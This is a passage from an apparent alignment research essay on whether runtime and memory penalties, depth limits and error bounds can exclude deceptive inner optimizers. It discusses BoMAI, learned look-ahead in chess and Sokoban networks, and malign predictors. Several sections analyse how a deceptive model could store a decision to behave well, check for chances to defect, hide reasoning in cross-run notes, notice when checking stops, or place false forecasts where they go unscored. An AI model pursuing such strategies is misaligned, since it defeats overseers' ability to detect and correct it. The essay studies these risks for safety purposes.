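The evidence for the assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at ten simulated control tasks from OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments for reinforcement learning. For each task, they took the above-median agent with the smallest neural network, used the width of its widest layer as a measure of memory, and compared this with the number of variables that describe the environment. Agents in larger environments generally had wider networks. The agent for a pendulum with three variables used 8 units, and the agent for a walking robot with 24 variables used 400. But the agent for a harder course with the same robot, also with 24 variables,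 used 1,600. The programmers also had no particular reason to make their networks as small as possible. Cohen and colleagues say the data are inconclusive, and suggest comparing pairs of environments in which one contains everything in the other.

The assumption may hold by only a small margin. David Krueger won a prize in Cohen's discussion for objecting that a model could reuse its simulation of human thoughts to simulate future events. An accurate model of the room has to include the operator, who has expectations about the outside world. A harmful model could use these expectations as its forecast, so modeling the outside world might take very little extra memory. The smaller the margin, the stronger the penalty has to be. If the harmful model needs 1,000 more bits of memory but its program is 5,000 bits shorter, $\beta$ has to be below $1/32$ for the benign model to start ahead. If it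 needs only 10 more bits of memory, with the same difference in program length, $\beta$ has to be below $2^{-500}$.

A strong penalty also delays useful models. At $\beta = 1/2$, a world-model that needs a billion more bits of memory than a crude one starts a billion bits behind. If it predicts each episode 1,000 bits better, it catches up after a million episodes. At $\beta = 1/32$, catching up takes five million episodes.

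The compact reasoners that Dai and Christiano described as a problem for speed priors are harder to exclude. Suppose that an exact model of the room takes $10^{12}$ bits of memory, while a reasoner uses $10^{10}$ for a rough model of the room and $10^9$ for a rough model of the outside. The reasoner then needs about a ninetieth of the memory of the exact model. This is consistent with the assumption, which covers only models whose errors stay small over the entire future. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of a visible error in each episode will almost certainly make one within ten million episodes. Until then, however, such a reasoner could rank first, and neither the assumption nor the theorem applies to it.

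The penalty still gives some protection in this early period. A rough model of the room alone doesn't need the $10^9$ bits that the reasoner uses to model the outside, so it would start far ahead if it predicted equally well, but whether it could is an open question. A reasoner can save memory by recomputing things instead of storing them, and the prior doesn't penalize the time this takes. Forty bits are enough to count a trillion repetitions. A deceptive reasoner can therefore decide again in every episode to behave well, and the prior penalizes only the memory it needs for this at any one moment.

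The penalty also does not exclude simulated civilizations, because it applies only to memory used during an episode. Lloyd estimates that our universe holds $10^{90}$ bits, so at $\beta = 1/2$ simulating all of it during an episode would incur a penalty of $10^{90}$ bits, compared with 399 bits under the simpler speed prior. But a civilization could evolve and plan between episodes in the unlimited store, and leave only a small program in the other store to act during the episode.

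If that program later acts against BoMAI's users, it makes wrong predictions and loses weight. Christiano pointed out in the discussion of the first draft that a harmful model can lead BoMAI to tamper with its reward only finitely many times, because each time the model's predictions differ from those of the true model. On that view, a guarantee about the limit hardly needs a special prior. Cohen replied that the design was meant to reach the limit without dangerous behavior along the way. But the theorem bounds neither the number of early errors nor the time at which they stop, and a single error could be irreversible.

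Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument about this period. They argue that BoMAI should quickly learn that opening the door ends its reward, especially if the mentor demonstrates it, and should learn this long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. This seems plausible for an agent that learns about the world gradually, but less so for one that starts with a large store of human knowledge, as language models do.

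### Storing the decision to behave well

The first draft of Cohen's design also shows how storage can defeat a runtime penalty. The draft penalized the steps a world-model took in each episode, but not the steps needed to write the world-model down. Christiano noticed that a short program could calculate the right predictions for the first $N$ episodes in advance, for every possible sequence of actions and replies, and store them in a table for the world-model to look up. The program's description would grow by little more than the description of $N$, which can be short even when $N$ is astronomically large. The penalty would therefore have no effect for longer than anyone could run the agent. Cohen accepted the objection and changed the prior to count the machine's states, so that a large table reduces a model's weight.

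A deceptive model can use the same trick on a smaller scale. *Musings on the Speed Prior* points out that the model can deduce once which behavior training rewards and store the answer, so that only the lookup adds to its runtime.

Suppose each action takes $10^9$ steps of ordinary work, and the deduction takes $10^6$. A deceptive model that repeats the deduction before every action is 0.1% slower than an honest one. If it instead makes the deduction once, stores the result and uses it for a million actions, the deduction adds an average of one step per action. Looking up the result might take another ten, for a total of 11 extra steps instead of a million. A linear runtime penalty would then have to be about 90,000 times as strong to have the same effect. If the deceptive model's description is 1,000 bits shorter than the honest one's, the penalty needed to offset that advantage rises from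 0.001 bits per step to about 91. At that rate, the honest model's penalty for the ordinary work on each action would be about 91 billion bits.

The trick works only if storage isn't penalized. If the model's own description has to include what training rewards, the model loses its saving in length. In the earlier example, the honest program's rule took 5,000 bits and the deceptive program's goal and connecting code took 500. If the deceptive program also stores a 5,000-bit description of what training rewards, and a memory penalty counts each of those bits like a bit of program, its total is 5,500 bits, 500 more than the honest program's. Limits on runtime and memory therefore work better together, since a model limited in only one can use more of the other.

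A deceptive model needs hardly any memory to store only the conclusion "behave well for now", but it still has to notice when it has a chance to defect. Carlsmith thought this could take more computation than the original decision to behave well. The model can save time by checking less often. If a check takes a million steps and the model makes one before every thousandth action, checking takes an average of 1,000 steps per action, but the model will miss opportunities that last for only a few actions.

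### Kinds of memory in trained systems

Trained systems can keep a conclusion in their weights, in the state they build up during a run, or in notes that later runs read. The extra runtime depends on how many actions share the deduction:

| Where the conclusion is | What writes it | How long it lasts | Extra steps per action for a $10^6$-step deduction, besides the lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training | Until further training changes it | None |
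| State within a run | The model, as it runs | Until the run ends | $10^6$ divided by the actions left in the run |
| Notes kept across runs | The model or its software | Until someone deletes or replaces them | $10^6$ divided by the actions in all runs that use the notes |

The weights store the information available to a model at the start of every run. The model doesn't have to recompute this information, but storing it uses parameters that could serve other purposes. The model also can't write a conclusion directly into its weights, because the training process changes them. If training does store "behave well" as a direct habit, Cohen and Hutter's argument about the scheming part of a network applies, and training might remove the hidden reasoning and leave only the good behavior. Since the weights usually stay fixed once the model is in use, a stored belief that training is continuing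 could become false without the model detecting the change.

State within a run lets a model reuse earlier work. A transformer keeps intermediate results for each token it has processed, and later tokens can look them up. Longer runs therefore spread the work of a deduction over more actions. A million-step deduction averages 100,000 steps per action in a run of ten actions, but only one step per action in a run of a million. However, if the deduction takes the first 40 layers, later tokens can look up the result only from layer 41 onward. To use the result in earlier layers, the model must write it out as text and read it back.

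Many agents in 2026 work through long contexts and keep notes in files that they reread in later sessions. With notes, an agent can spread one deduction over many runs, and several copies of a model can share the work. An agent can also compare situations over time, for example to see whether people have stopped checking a certain kind of work. A model that starts every run with only its weights and the current input can do none of this. However, notes are easier to inspect than a network's internal state, so a deceptive agent would have to disguise what it wrote or risk discovery. Deleting all notes after every task would prevent agents from using them for deception, but an agent on a project that lasts for days also needs its notes for honest work.

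Memory across runs doesn't give an agent a reason to plan across them. BoMAI learns from its entire history, and its world-models have unlimited storage between episodes, but it maximizes only the current episode's reward. Notes help a deceptive model because it already has a goal that extends beyond the current run.

Whether training selects a deceptive model depends more on the memory available during training than on the memory available later. If every training run starts without notes and lasts 1,000 actions, the deduction adds 1,000 steps to each action, all of which count toward a runtime penalty. Longer runs or notes in deployment can't change which model training selected. But developers who want agents to use notes well have a reason to train them with notes, and the more runs share those notes, the less a runtime penalty can penalize deception.

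## Limits on depth, and search found inside trained networks

Storage lets a model reuse earlier work, but a transformer also has limited depth, which is the number of operations it can do one after another before it outputs a token. An inner optimizer has to predict the result of an action, and then what would follow from that result, so it must do some of its steps in sequence.

### Why the number of steps per token is fixed

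A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token it has read, and each layer updates all these hidden states at once. To update the state at position 100, layer 5 can use what layer 4 computed at positions 1 to 100, but not what layer 5 computes at other positions. Information therefore moves up one layer each time it passes to a later position, and the model feeds only the output token back into the first layer.

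A model with 40 layers thus has 40 rounds of computation per token, whether its prompt has ten tokens or a million. A longer prompt only adds work within each round. If the model writes 500 tokens, the last one can depend on a chain of 20,000 rounds, but that chain passes through the written text 499 times.

### Transformers as constant-depth circuits

A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists describe an algorithm by a family of circuits, one for each input length $n$. The class $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains the problems that such a family can solve with constant depth and size at most polynomial in $n$. Each gate can read any number of inputs, and the allowed gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists counting, sorting, multiplication, division and adding up $n$ numbers among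 the problems these circuits can solve.

The first proofs that transformers fit in this class covered simplified attention. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) allowed the circuits for different input lengths to be unrelated. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) shows that unrelated circuits can recognize any set of strings made of a single symbol, even an undecidable one, because there is only one such string of each length and each circuit only has to store one answer. *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits* (2023) ruled this out by requiring one procedure, with very little memory, to build the circuits for all lengths.

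William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal extended the result to ordinary attention in 2023. Their theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, a context length polynomial in $n$, and numbers stored with about $\log n$ bits. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) points out that proving a problem lies outside this uniform version of $\mathsf{TC}^0$ also proves that no such transformer can solve it in one pass.

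If a transformer's numerical precision stays constant as inputs get longer, it can't count accurately over its whole context, and it falls into a smaller class, $\mathsf{AC}^0$, which lacks majority gates. Circuits in $\mathsf{AC}^0$ can't tell whether a long string contains an odd or even number of 1s, and on random strings they do barely better than chance.

All of these results describe what happens as inputs grow. For any fixed input length, a large enough circuit can be a lookup table, so the theorems don't give the length at which a particular 60-layer model starts to fail.

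### How written steps remove the limit

A transformer that writes its work down can imitate a circuit of any depth. It computes each gate in one pass by looking up the values of the gate's inputs among the earlier tokens, applying the gate's operation and writing the result as a token. The number of passes can grow with the size of the problem. Two groups of researchers used arguments of this kind in 2024 to prove that polynomially many written steps are enough for any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

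He and colleagues ask what a trained model can still do if someone removes its written reasoning. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of a fixed depth and polynomial size can reach on it. Their main results hold however the model was trained:

- If someone replaces the reasoning with text that doesn't depend on it, accuracy falls to the ceiling or below.
- If a model's accuracy is above the ceiling, no shallow computation can produce reasoning that closely resembles the model's own.
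- Once the reasoning is complete, a shallow circuit can read the answer from it as accurately as the model does.

Tokens without content, such as a row of dots, add computation but no depth. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that certain narrow transformers can solve more problems with such tokens, because they can do more work in parallel. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that enough of this padding lets a transformer solve every problem in a uniform version of $\mathsf{TC}^0$. The model also has to repeat its layers more times as the input grows to solve problems outside that class.

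### Which limits rest on unproved assumptions

The proof that transformers fit in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ rules out a useful task only if that task lies outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$. The standard test case is the word problem for the group $A_5$. A regular icosahedron has 60 rotations that leave it looking the same, and the problem is to find its final orientation after $n$ of them are applied in turn. A circuit can solve this in logarithmic depth by combining the rotations in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. This places the problem in $\mathsf{NC}^1$, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits with two-input gates can solve in logarithmic depth. It is also as hard as any problem in $\mathsf{NC}^1$, so the constant depth of $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is enough for it only if the two classes are equal, and nobody has proved that they differ.

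| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| A fixed-depth transformer with about $\log n$ bits of precision lies in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ | Proved |
| With constant precision, it can't compute the parity of long inputs | Proved |
| With about $\log n$ bits, it can't track a long series of rotations in one pass | True if $\mathsf{TC}^0 \neq \mathsf{NC}^1$, which is open |
| Circuits of logarithmic depth can't solve every planning problem with known probabilities | True under widely believed conjectures, which are open |

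The last row matters most for inner optimizers, and it comes from a 1987 result that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite. Work on training also uses the same kind of assumption. For instance, the hardness result in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) depends on the conjectured gap between constant and logarithmic depth.

Recent results are a reason for caution about such conjectures. The textbook method for checking whether three of $n$ numbers add up to zero takes about $n^2$ steps. For decades nobody found a substantially faster one, and many researchers assumed that none existed. They made the same assumption about the $n^3$ steps for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions in October, reducing the steps to about $n^{1.9992}$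 and $n^{2.9995}$. The AI model Claude discovered the algorithm, which skips the parts of a fast matrix multiplication that the answer doesn't need.

A larger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), was disproved within weeks. It holds that testing whether a logical formula can be true takes time exponential in its number of variables, even if each clause has only three variables. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Anthropic and OpenAI both posted disproofs in late October, and that a simpler one followed a month later.

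None of this is directly about depth. In the three-number problem, for example, a circuit can test every triple at the same time, so it needs only constant depth however long the best sequential algorithm takes. With 1,000 numbers there are about 166 million triples, so the circuit needs many gates but no long chain of them. The refutations do show that decades without a better algorithm are weak evidence that none exists, and the belief that $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and $\mathsf{NC}^1$ differ rests partly on such evidence.

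There has also been progress on proving limits. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that computing the permanent of a matrix requires arithmetic circuits of more than polynomial size. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve, from 97% to 95% after the exponential time hypothesis was disproved. The permanent result raised it to 96%. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), expects no proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime, because it would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights. He and colleagues listed $\mathsf{TC}^0$ versus $\mathsf{NC}^1$ as open in September, and none of these later results settles it.

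If the two classes turned out to be equal, a transformer would still have a fixed number of layers, but we would be less confident that long computations have no shallow shortcuts.

### Measuring the depth of real models

Opaque serial depth quantifies the limit for a particular model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues build their circuits from gates that either combine two numbers, by an operation such as addition or taking the maximum, or apply a reasonably smooth function to a single number. Finding the shallowest circuit for a network is probably intractable, but the depth of any circuit that computes the same function is an upper bound, and the network's code already describes one such circuit.

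The algorithm works backwards from each output that counts as interpretable until it reaches another interpretable point. At each operation, it adds the operation's own depth to that of the deepest path leading into it. Adding $k$ numbers in pairs has a depth of $\lceil \log_2 k \rceil$. For example, a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output has a total depth of 9. The first hidden layer multiplies and then applies its activation function, for a depth of 2. The second multiplies, adds four numbers and applies its activation function, for 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The output multiplies and adds four numbers, for 1 + 2 = 3.

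Their bound of 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model comes from the formula

$$4{,}370 + 8\log_2 T$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the context, here the maximum of 32,768. Doubling the context adds only 8. An automatic version of the calculation takes seconds instead of hours and overestimates the hand-calculated bounds by about 28%.

Nathan Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research use different gates in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. Each gate can compute any function of two 32-bit values, and a circuit can have up to $10^{26}$ gates. In their definition, a chain ends at a point if the model first learned to produce human-understandable output there, and its developers have neither added new kinds of output since nor trained it to treat that output as some other kind of data.

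Their bound for the same Gemma model is 1,954. It has 22 layers that read only the last 512 tokens, each with a depth of 73, and four that read the whole context, each with a depth of 79. Producing the output token adds 32:

$$22 \times 73 + 4 \times 79 + 32 = 1{,}954.$$

The bound for the same model is less than half of the earlier one because the more flexible gates can do several small operations at once and the calculation runs more of the network in parallel. Neither figure measures the number of reasoning steps. Most of the depth comes from adding up long lists of numbers, so a layer with a depth of 73 may contribute one useful step to a plan or none.

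Depth has grown slowly. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, a hidden state of $d$ numbers and a context of $S$ tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

$$L\,(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17).$$

Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, while doubling the width adds only 4 to the depth of each layer. Across open-weight models, depth has risen roughly as the 0.26 power of the number of active parameters (those used for each token), so a model with ten times as many active parameters is about 1.8 times as deep. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, depth is expected to double every three to four years. No open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000.

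Some of these figures are misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's depth of about 12,200 comes from repeated normalizations that each operate on only 16 numbers and involve no learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition of depth.

Other architectures could raise the limit much faster. Repeating the whole stack of layers $k$ times before each token multiplies a model's depth by $k$, and feeding the hidden state back to the first layer for 1,000 steps, without converting it to text, multiplies it by 1,000. If the Gemma model did the latter, its bound would be nearly two million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find no bound in terms of layers and tokens for a model that keeps rereading and rewriting an uninterpretable memory.

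### How much look-ahead fits in a pass

Suppose a transformer has 60 layers and uses 12 of them to read its situation and produce an output. That leaves 48 for looking ahead. If each step of lookahead takes two layers, one to gather the relevant information and one to compute the result, then 24 steps fit in a forward pass. If each step takes three layers, 16 fit.

This count assumes that the network follows its plan from the first step to the last. It could do better by working in parallel:

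| Method | Steps at two layers each | Steps at three layers each | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward from the current situation | 24 | 16 | Room for the lines it follows |
| Forward, and backward from the goal | 48 | 32 | A known end point |
| Joining segments, so that length doubles each time | About 17 million | 65,536 | Room for every segment it might need |

The result in the last row depends on having very few possible situations, so it doesn't extend to chess, which has far too many positions. With 1,000 situations, a table of the best route between every pair has a million entries. To double the length of the routes, the network has to try 1,000 midpoints for each entry, which is a billion combinations.

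Comparing alternatives in parallel doesn't add depth either, but it quickly uses up width. With 30 options at each step, there are 810,000 possible sequences of four steps and about $3 \times 10^{35}$ of 24 steps. A network that looks far ahead in one pass therefore has to discard nearly all the options early, using learned estimates of which are promising.

He and colleagues measured something similar with the rotation task. They trained small transformers to give the running result after every rotation, without writing anything down in between. Networks with two layers stayed correct for about 8 rotations, those with four layers for about 30, and those with eight layers for about 110. Combining 110 rotations one after another takes 109 operations, far more than the network's eight layers. Combining them in pairs takes seven rounds, and series of 8 and 30 rotations take three and five. The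 results fit a parallel method, though accuracy alone doesn't establish which method the networks use. The task also required no search, because the input gave every rotation.

A deceptive model could still decide to behave well within this limit. Carlsmith supposed that this decision takes about ten steps, which at three layers per step would use 30 of the 48 layers. A long, original plan would be much harder to fit into a pass, unless training had already stored parts of it in the weights.

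### Evidence of search in trained networks

A network with room for look-ahead may not use it. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues tested whether the neural network in Leela Chess Zero does. Leela normally combines this network with a separate program that searches through moves. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without that program, so it picked each move in one pass. The network is a transformer that treats each square of the board much as a language model treats a token.

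The researchers chose puzzles in which the best first move works only because of what follows. They then replaced the network's internal activations on one square at a time with activations from a slightly altered position, and measured how much this damaged its choice of move. Replacing the activations on squares that mattered only for a later move did unusually large damage. Some attention heads, which carry information between squares, moved information from these squares to the square of the first move. A probe, a small model trained to read the activations, predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

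This is good evidence of look-ahead, since the interventions changed what the network did. It is weaker evidence of search, which also requires comparing alternatives. The 92% applies only to puzzles selected to have a single best line. A follow-up by Diogo Cruz, *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (2025), found signs that the network processes several lines of play, and information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far ahead it looks varies greatly between positions. At two layers per move, about seven moves would fit in the network's 15 layers, but nobody has shown that it divides its layers this way.

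The most complete evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. One wrong push can make a level unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned by trial and error, with no planning algorithm or model of the game built in. For each square, they trained probes to read the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these directions map the agent's plan.

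Bush and colleagues observed the agent forming plans by extending routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. The agent changed routes that turned out not to work. When they wrote a different route into its internal state, the agent tended to follow it. The agent began forming these plans at about the same point in training as it began solving more levels when given extra time to compute before moving.

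In *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban* (2024), Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues found that an agent of the same type sometimes walks in circles on difficult levels before it pushes a box. These harmless moves give it more passes in which to plan, much as writing tokens gives a language model more passes. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque and colleagues traced part of the mechanism. Some parts of the network store a direction of movement for each square, others extend these directions into paths, and the strength of the activations determines which of two competing paths survives. The network plans for each box separately, which an ordinary search program wouldn't do.

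Unlike a fixed-depth transformer, this agent runs its three layers three times per move and carries its internal state from one move to the next. After ten moves, information may have passed through 90 rounds of computation. The experiments show that a small network can learn to search when it can keep working on the same plan, but they don't show that a transformer would learn to carry out a search within one pass.

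Transformers can run a simpler kind of optimization in a single pass, as Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023). They gave transformers several pairs of numbers $(x_i, y_i)$ related by an unknown linear rule, and asked for the $y$ that belongs to a new $x$. One way to solve this is to guess $y = wx$, start with $w = 0$ and improve $w$ by gradient descent on the squared error. After one step of size $\eta$, the prediction is

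$$\eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x).$$

A simplified attention layer computes this kind of sum. It compares the new $x$ with each earlier $x_i$ and adds up the $y_i$, weighting each by how closely its $x_i$ matches, so one layer can carry out one step.

For example, take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a step size of 0.1 and a new $x$ of 3. The right answer is 6. The first layer predicts 3, the second 4.5 and the third 5.25, and each layer halves the remaining error. In this method, the number of layers limits how far the optimization gets. Von Oswald and colleagues found that their trained networks closely matched gradient descent in their predictions and weights. But they used small networks, mostly with simplified attention, on artificial problems. A large language model that learns from examples in its prompt may do it differently.

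In each case, the search serves the task that training rewarded. The chess network looks for winning moves, the Sokoban agent gets boxes onto targets, and the regression networks reduce prediction error. The experiments found no misaligned goals, but they weren't designed to look for them. They do count against the idea that a network of limited size or depth can only store habits. The Sokoban agent comes closest to Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an inner optimizer, because it builds plans, compares them and drops the worse ones. It is less clear that the agent represents an objective separable from its knowledge of the game.

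### What language models can do without writing

There is more evidence about what large language models can solve in one pass than about how they solve it. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) had models answer math problems immediately and compared their success with the time that people need. Claude Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems that would take a typical participant in a US high-school math competition 3.5 minutes. This time had been doubling about every nine months, much faster than Sheffield and colleagues' estimate for depth, so models may be getting better at using the depth they have. Claude Opus 4.5 also estimated the human times, so the trend is more informative than the exact number.

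He and colleagues took the opposite approach, letting models reason in writing and then replacing the reasoning with filler before they answered. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the accuracy of four open-weight models fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. They still solved 13% to 33% of the problems, and the largest model solved the most. On the 2024 AIME, a harder competition, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points.

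Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, because the sentence with the answer was still there. Shuffling individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as deleting all the reasoning, even though the answer still appeared in 33% to 45% of the shuffled texts.

The depth limit doesn't explain all of these losses. He and colleagues also gave the Qwen3 models rotation problems in words. Without written reasoning, no model got more than 3% right, even with only four rotations. The models did just as badly on easier versions of the task that a constant-depth circuit can solve for any number of rotations. A single pass could in principle have solved these versions, but training hadn't taught the models how. Similarly, the small transformers that worked without writing reached only 25% accuracy on one of the easier versions with 128 steps, although a shallow circuit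 could have reached 100%.

Further training might therefore give a model an ability it lacks today without adding layers. Sheffield and colleagues see this as a difficulty for any test of what models can do without writing out their reasoning. A model that is only told to answer at once may not use its full ability, or may hide it. Extensive training on the test tasks avoids this, but may also teach the model new abilities.

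## Hard cut-offs, error bounds and trained networks

Cut-off induction works like Solomonoff induction, except that it considers only programs up to a fixed length $N$ and stops each one after $T$ steps. These cut-offs limit a Bayesian predictor much as a fixed number of layers limits a transformer. The method is computable, and there is a theorem about how well it predicts. Whether that theorem protects against malign programs is disputed.

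### Deriving the error bound

*From SLT to AIT* (2025), by Lucius Bushnaq of the interpretability company Goodfire, gives a full treatment. Its predictor starts by giving every program of exactly $N$ bits the same weight, $2^{-N}$. Shorter programs still get more total weight because they have more versions of length $N$. A machine that reads its program from left to right never reaches the bits after the part it needs, so a 1,000-bit program has $2^{N-1000}$ versions that differ only in the unread bits at the end. Their total weight is $2^{N-1000} \times 2^{-N} = 2^{-1000}$, the same as under the Solomonoff prior.

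Now take any program $p$ that stays within the limits, and let $K$ be its length without the padding. The weighted average gives the data at least $2^{-K}$ times the probability that $p$ gives them. Taking logarithms, the total loss in bits satisfies

$$L_{\text{cut-off}} \le L_p + K.$$

This is the usual bound for a weighted average. The runtime limit changes which programs we can use as $p$, but not the proof. Suppose a 500-bit program describes the source of the data perfectly but takes $10^{40}$ steps, and the data are random enough that even this program loses 0.2 bits per prediction. With a limit of $10^9$ steps, the best remaining program might be 1,000 bits long and lose 0.3 bits per prediction. After a million predictions, Solomonoff induction has lost at most 200,500 bits, and cut-off induction at most 301,000. Nearly all of the difference comes from the fast program's lower accuracy,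 and it grows with the number of predictions.

The bound is therefore useful only if a fast and accurate predictor exists. Bushnaq accepts that some problems probably don't have one, but people do find one for many real problems. Bushnaq doesn't know why, but suggests it may have to do with how well abstractions describe much of the world.

The choice of programming language also matters more than it does without a runtime limit. Suppose the limit is $10^9$ steps, and a 500-bit interpreter lets one machine run another's programs at a tenth of the speed. A program that takes $10^8$ steps on its own machine still meets the limit on the other, and the interpreter adds at most 500 bits to the bound, but a program that takes $2 \times 10^8$ steps exceeds the limit and is excluded.

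Like FAST, cut-off induction is computable but far from practical, since finding the 1,000-bit program in the example would mean searching $2^{1000}$ candidates. Bushnaq uses cut-off induction as a mental model of advanced AI because finite, computable things are easier to reason about.

### Errors that fit under the bound

Bushnaq had cited the bound earlier in 2025, in the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, as a reason to think that induction with cut-offs behaves sanely. Jeremy Gillen asked how we would know that the winning program generalizes well and has no goals of its own. Bushnaq pointed to the error bounds. Gillen replied that these limit only the total error, so an inner optimizer that predicts very well on average stays far below the limit and can choose when to predict falsely. He offered to pay perhaps $400 for a post showing that the bounds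 rule out inner optimizers.

A predictor loses 20 bits when it gives a probability of one in a million to something that then happens. If the best efficient predictor has 1,000 bits, the bound allows 50 errors of this size, at any point in the future. Smaller errors can also change a decision. Giving 10% to an event that deserved 90% adds about 3.2 bits, so the bound allows over 300 of those. Over a billion predictions, 1,000 bits averages to a millionth of a bit per prediction, which a test of average accuracy would never detect.

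However, a malign program may not be able to make all the errors the bound allows. Each 20-bit error divides its weight by about a million relative to an honest program that got the same prediction right. To make 50 such errors while still controlling the predictions, it needs a lead of about 1,000 bits. With a lead of 40 bits, the upper end of what Xu thought agents could gain from the anthropic update, it can make about two. Two may be enough if the first persuades someone to do something irreversible. A program can also rebuild its lead if it predicts better than its honest rivals the rest of the time. With an advantage of 0.001 bits per prediction, it regains the 20 bits needed for another error every 20,000 predictions.

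Some false predictions don't reduce a malign program's weight at all, such as those Gillen mentions about options that nobody is likely to choose. If a user asks what would follow from each of ten plans, the program could falsely forecast disaster for nine of them and describe the tenth correctly. The user carries out the tenth plan, that forecast comes true, and the other nine forecasts never count toward the total. The bound doesn't limit how often this can happen.

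Another comment in the exchange notes that the proof assumes programs only output predictions. On a real computer, a program might also try to interfere with the hardware it runs on.

Gillen seems right that the theorem guarantees competence and that a malign program can be competent. But the objection doesn't show that such a program would take the lead.

### Which programs win under a cut-off

A runtime limit usually excludes a full simulation of our universe, so the predictor's remaining hypotheses are not theories of physics in the ordinary sense. Gillen argues that the predictor works only because it searches by brute force through a huge number of programs until it finds one that does well, and that this program could easily be another, more efficient induction algorithm. We would then have to ask whether that algorithm has a malign prior and whether it has goals.

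Bushnaq doubted this would happen, because a program that runs an inductor which then runs a predictor is almost never the shortest way to write down that predictor. Gillen answered that the description of a moderately complex world can easily be longer than the description of an inductor.

Both points can be right, depending on the inductor's prior. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good approximation of the world takes 50,000 bits and an inductor takes 2,000. The inductor also loses bits while it learns from the data. If its prior is no better than the outer one, it loses up to another 50,000 bits before it finds the approximation, and comes out behind. If its prior suits the world better and gives the approximation a weight of $2^{-10{,}000}$, its total is 12,000 bits, and it comes out 38,000 bits ahead. The outcome therefore depends on whether a short program can contain a much better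 prior than "all programs of $N$ bits". Christiano's program that does science is one candidate. It would have to do all its research within $T$ steps, which rules out a brute-force search of its own.

The version in *From SLT to AIT* leaves less room for such programs. The predictor receives pairs of inputs and labels, but each program sees only the current input. A program can't learn from earlier pairs or count its predictions, so a malign one would have to recognize its opportunity from the current input alone. This protection weakens as inputs get longer. A language model's prompt, for instance, can contain many worked examples and often includes the date.

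### The bound for neural networks

Bushnaq's main result replaces programs with the parameter settings of a neural network. The predictor starts with a uniform prior over a bounded region of parameter space with volume $V$. It averages the predictions of all the networks in that region and shifts weight toward those that predict well.

Take some setting $w^*$ that predicts well. Let $V_\varepsilon$ be the volume of all settings whose log-probabilities match those of $w^*$ to within $\varepsilon$ bits on every possible input. After $n$ predictions,

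$$L_{\text{Bayes}} \le L_{w^*} + n\varepsilon + \log_2 \frac{V}{V_\varepsilon}.$$

The last term serves as the description length, and is the number of bits needed to single out the networks that behave like $w^*$. The proof is nearly the same as before. We ignore every network outside $V_\varepsilon$, and each network inside assigns the data at least $2^{-n\varepsilon}$ times the probability that $w^*$ assigns it.

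For example, suppose a solution depends on 1,000 parameters, and matching it to within $\varepsilon$ takes about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits of precision in each. With a tolerance of 0.001 bits per prediction and a million predictions, the description takes about 10,000 bits and the tolerance adds 1,000. A tolerance of one millionth would add only one bit, but the description would take about 20,000. The network could have a billion other parameters without changing these figures, as long as those parameters can take any value, like the unread bits at the end of a program.

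Bushnaq wanted to extend singular learning theory, the usual theory of Bayesian learning on neural networks. That theory assumes unlimited data, all drawn independently from one distribution. It is therefore of little use for a network that learns to classify animals from outdoor photographs and then has to classify them indoors. Bushnaq's bound needs neither assumption, so it still holds when the data change. However, $V_\varepsilon$ includes only networks that match $w^*$ on all inputs, rather than on average over the training data. This makes the volume smaller and the bound looser, though we can leave out inputs that we are sure will never occur.

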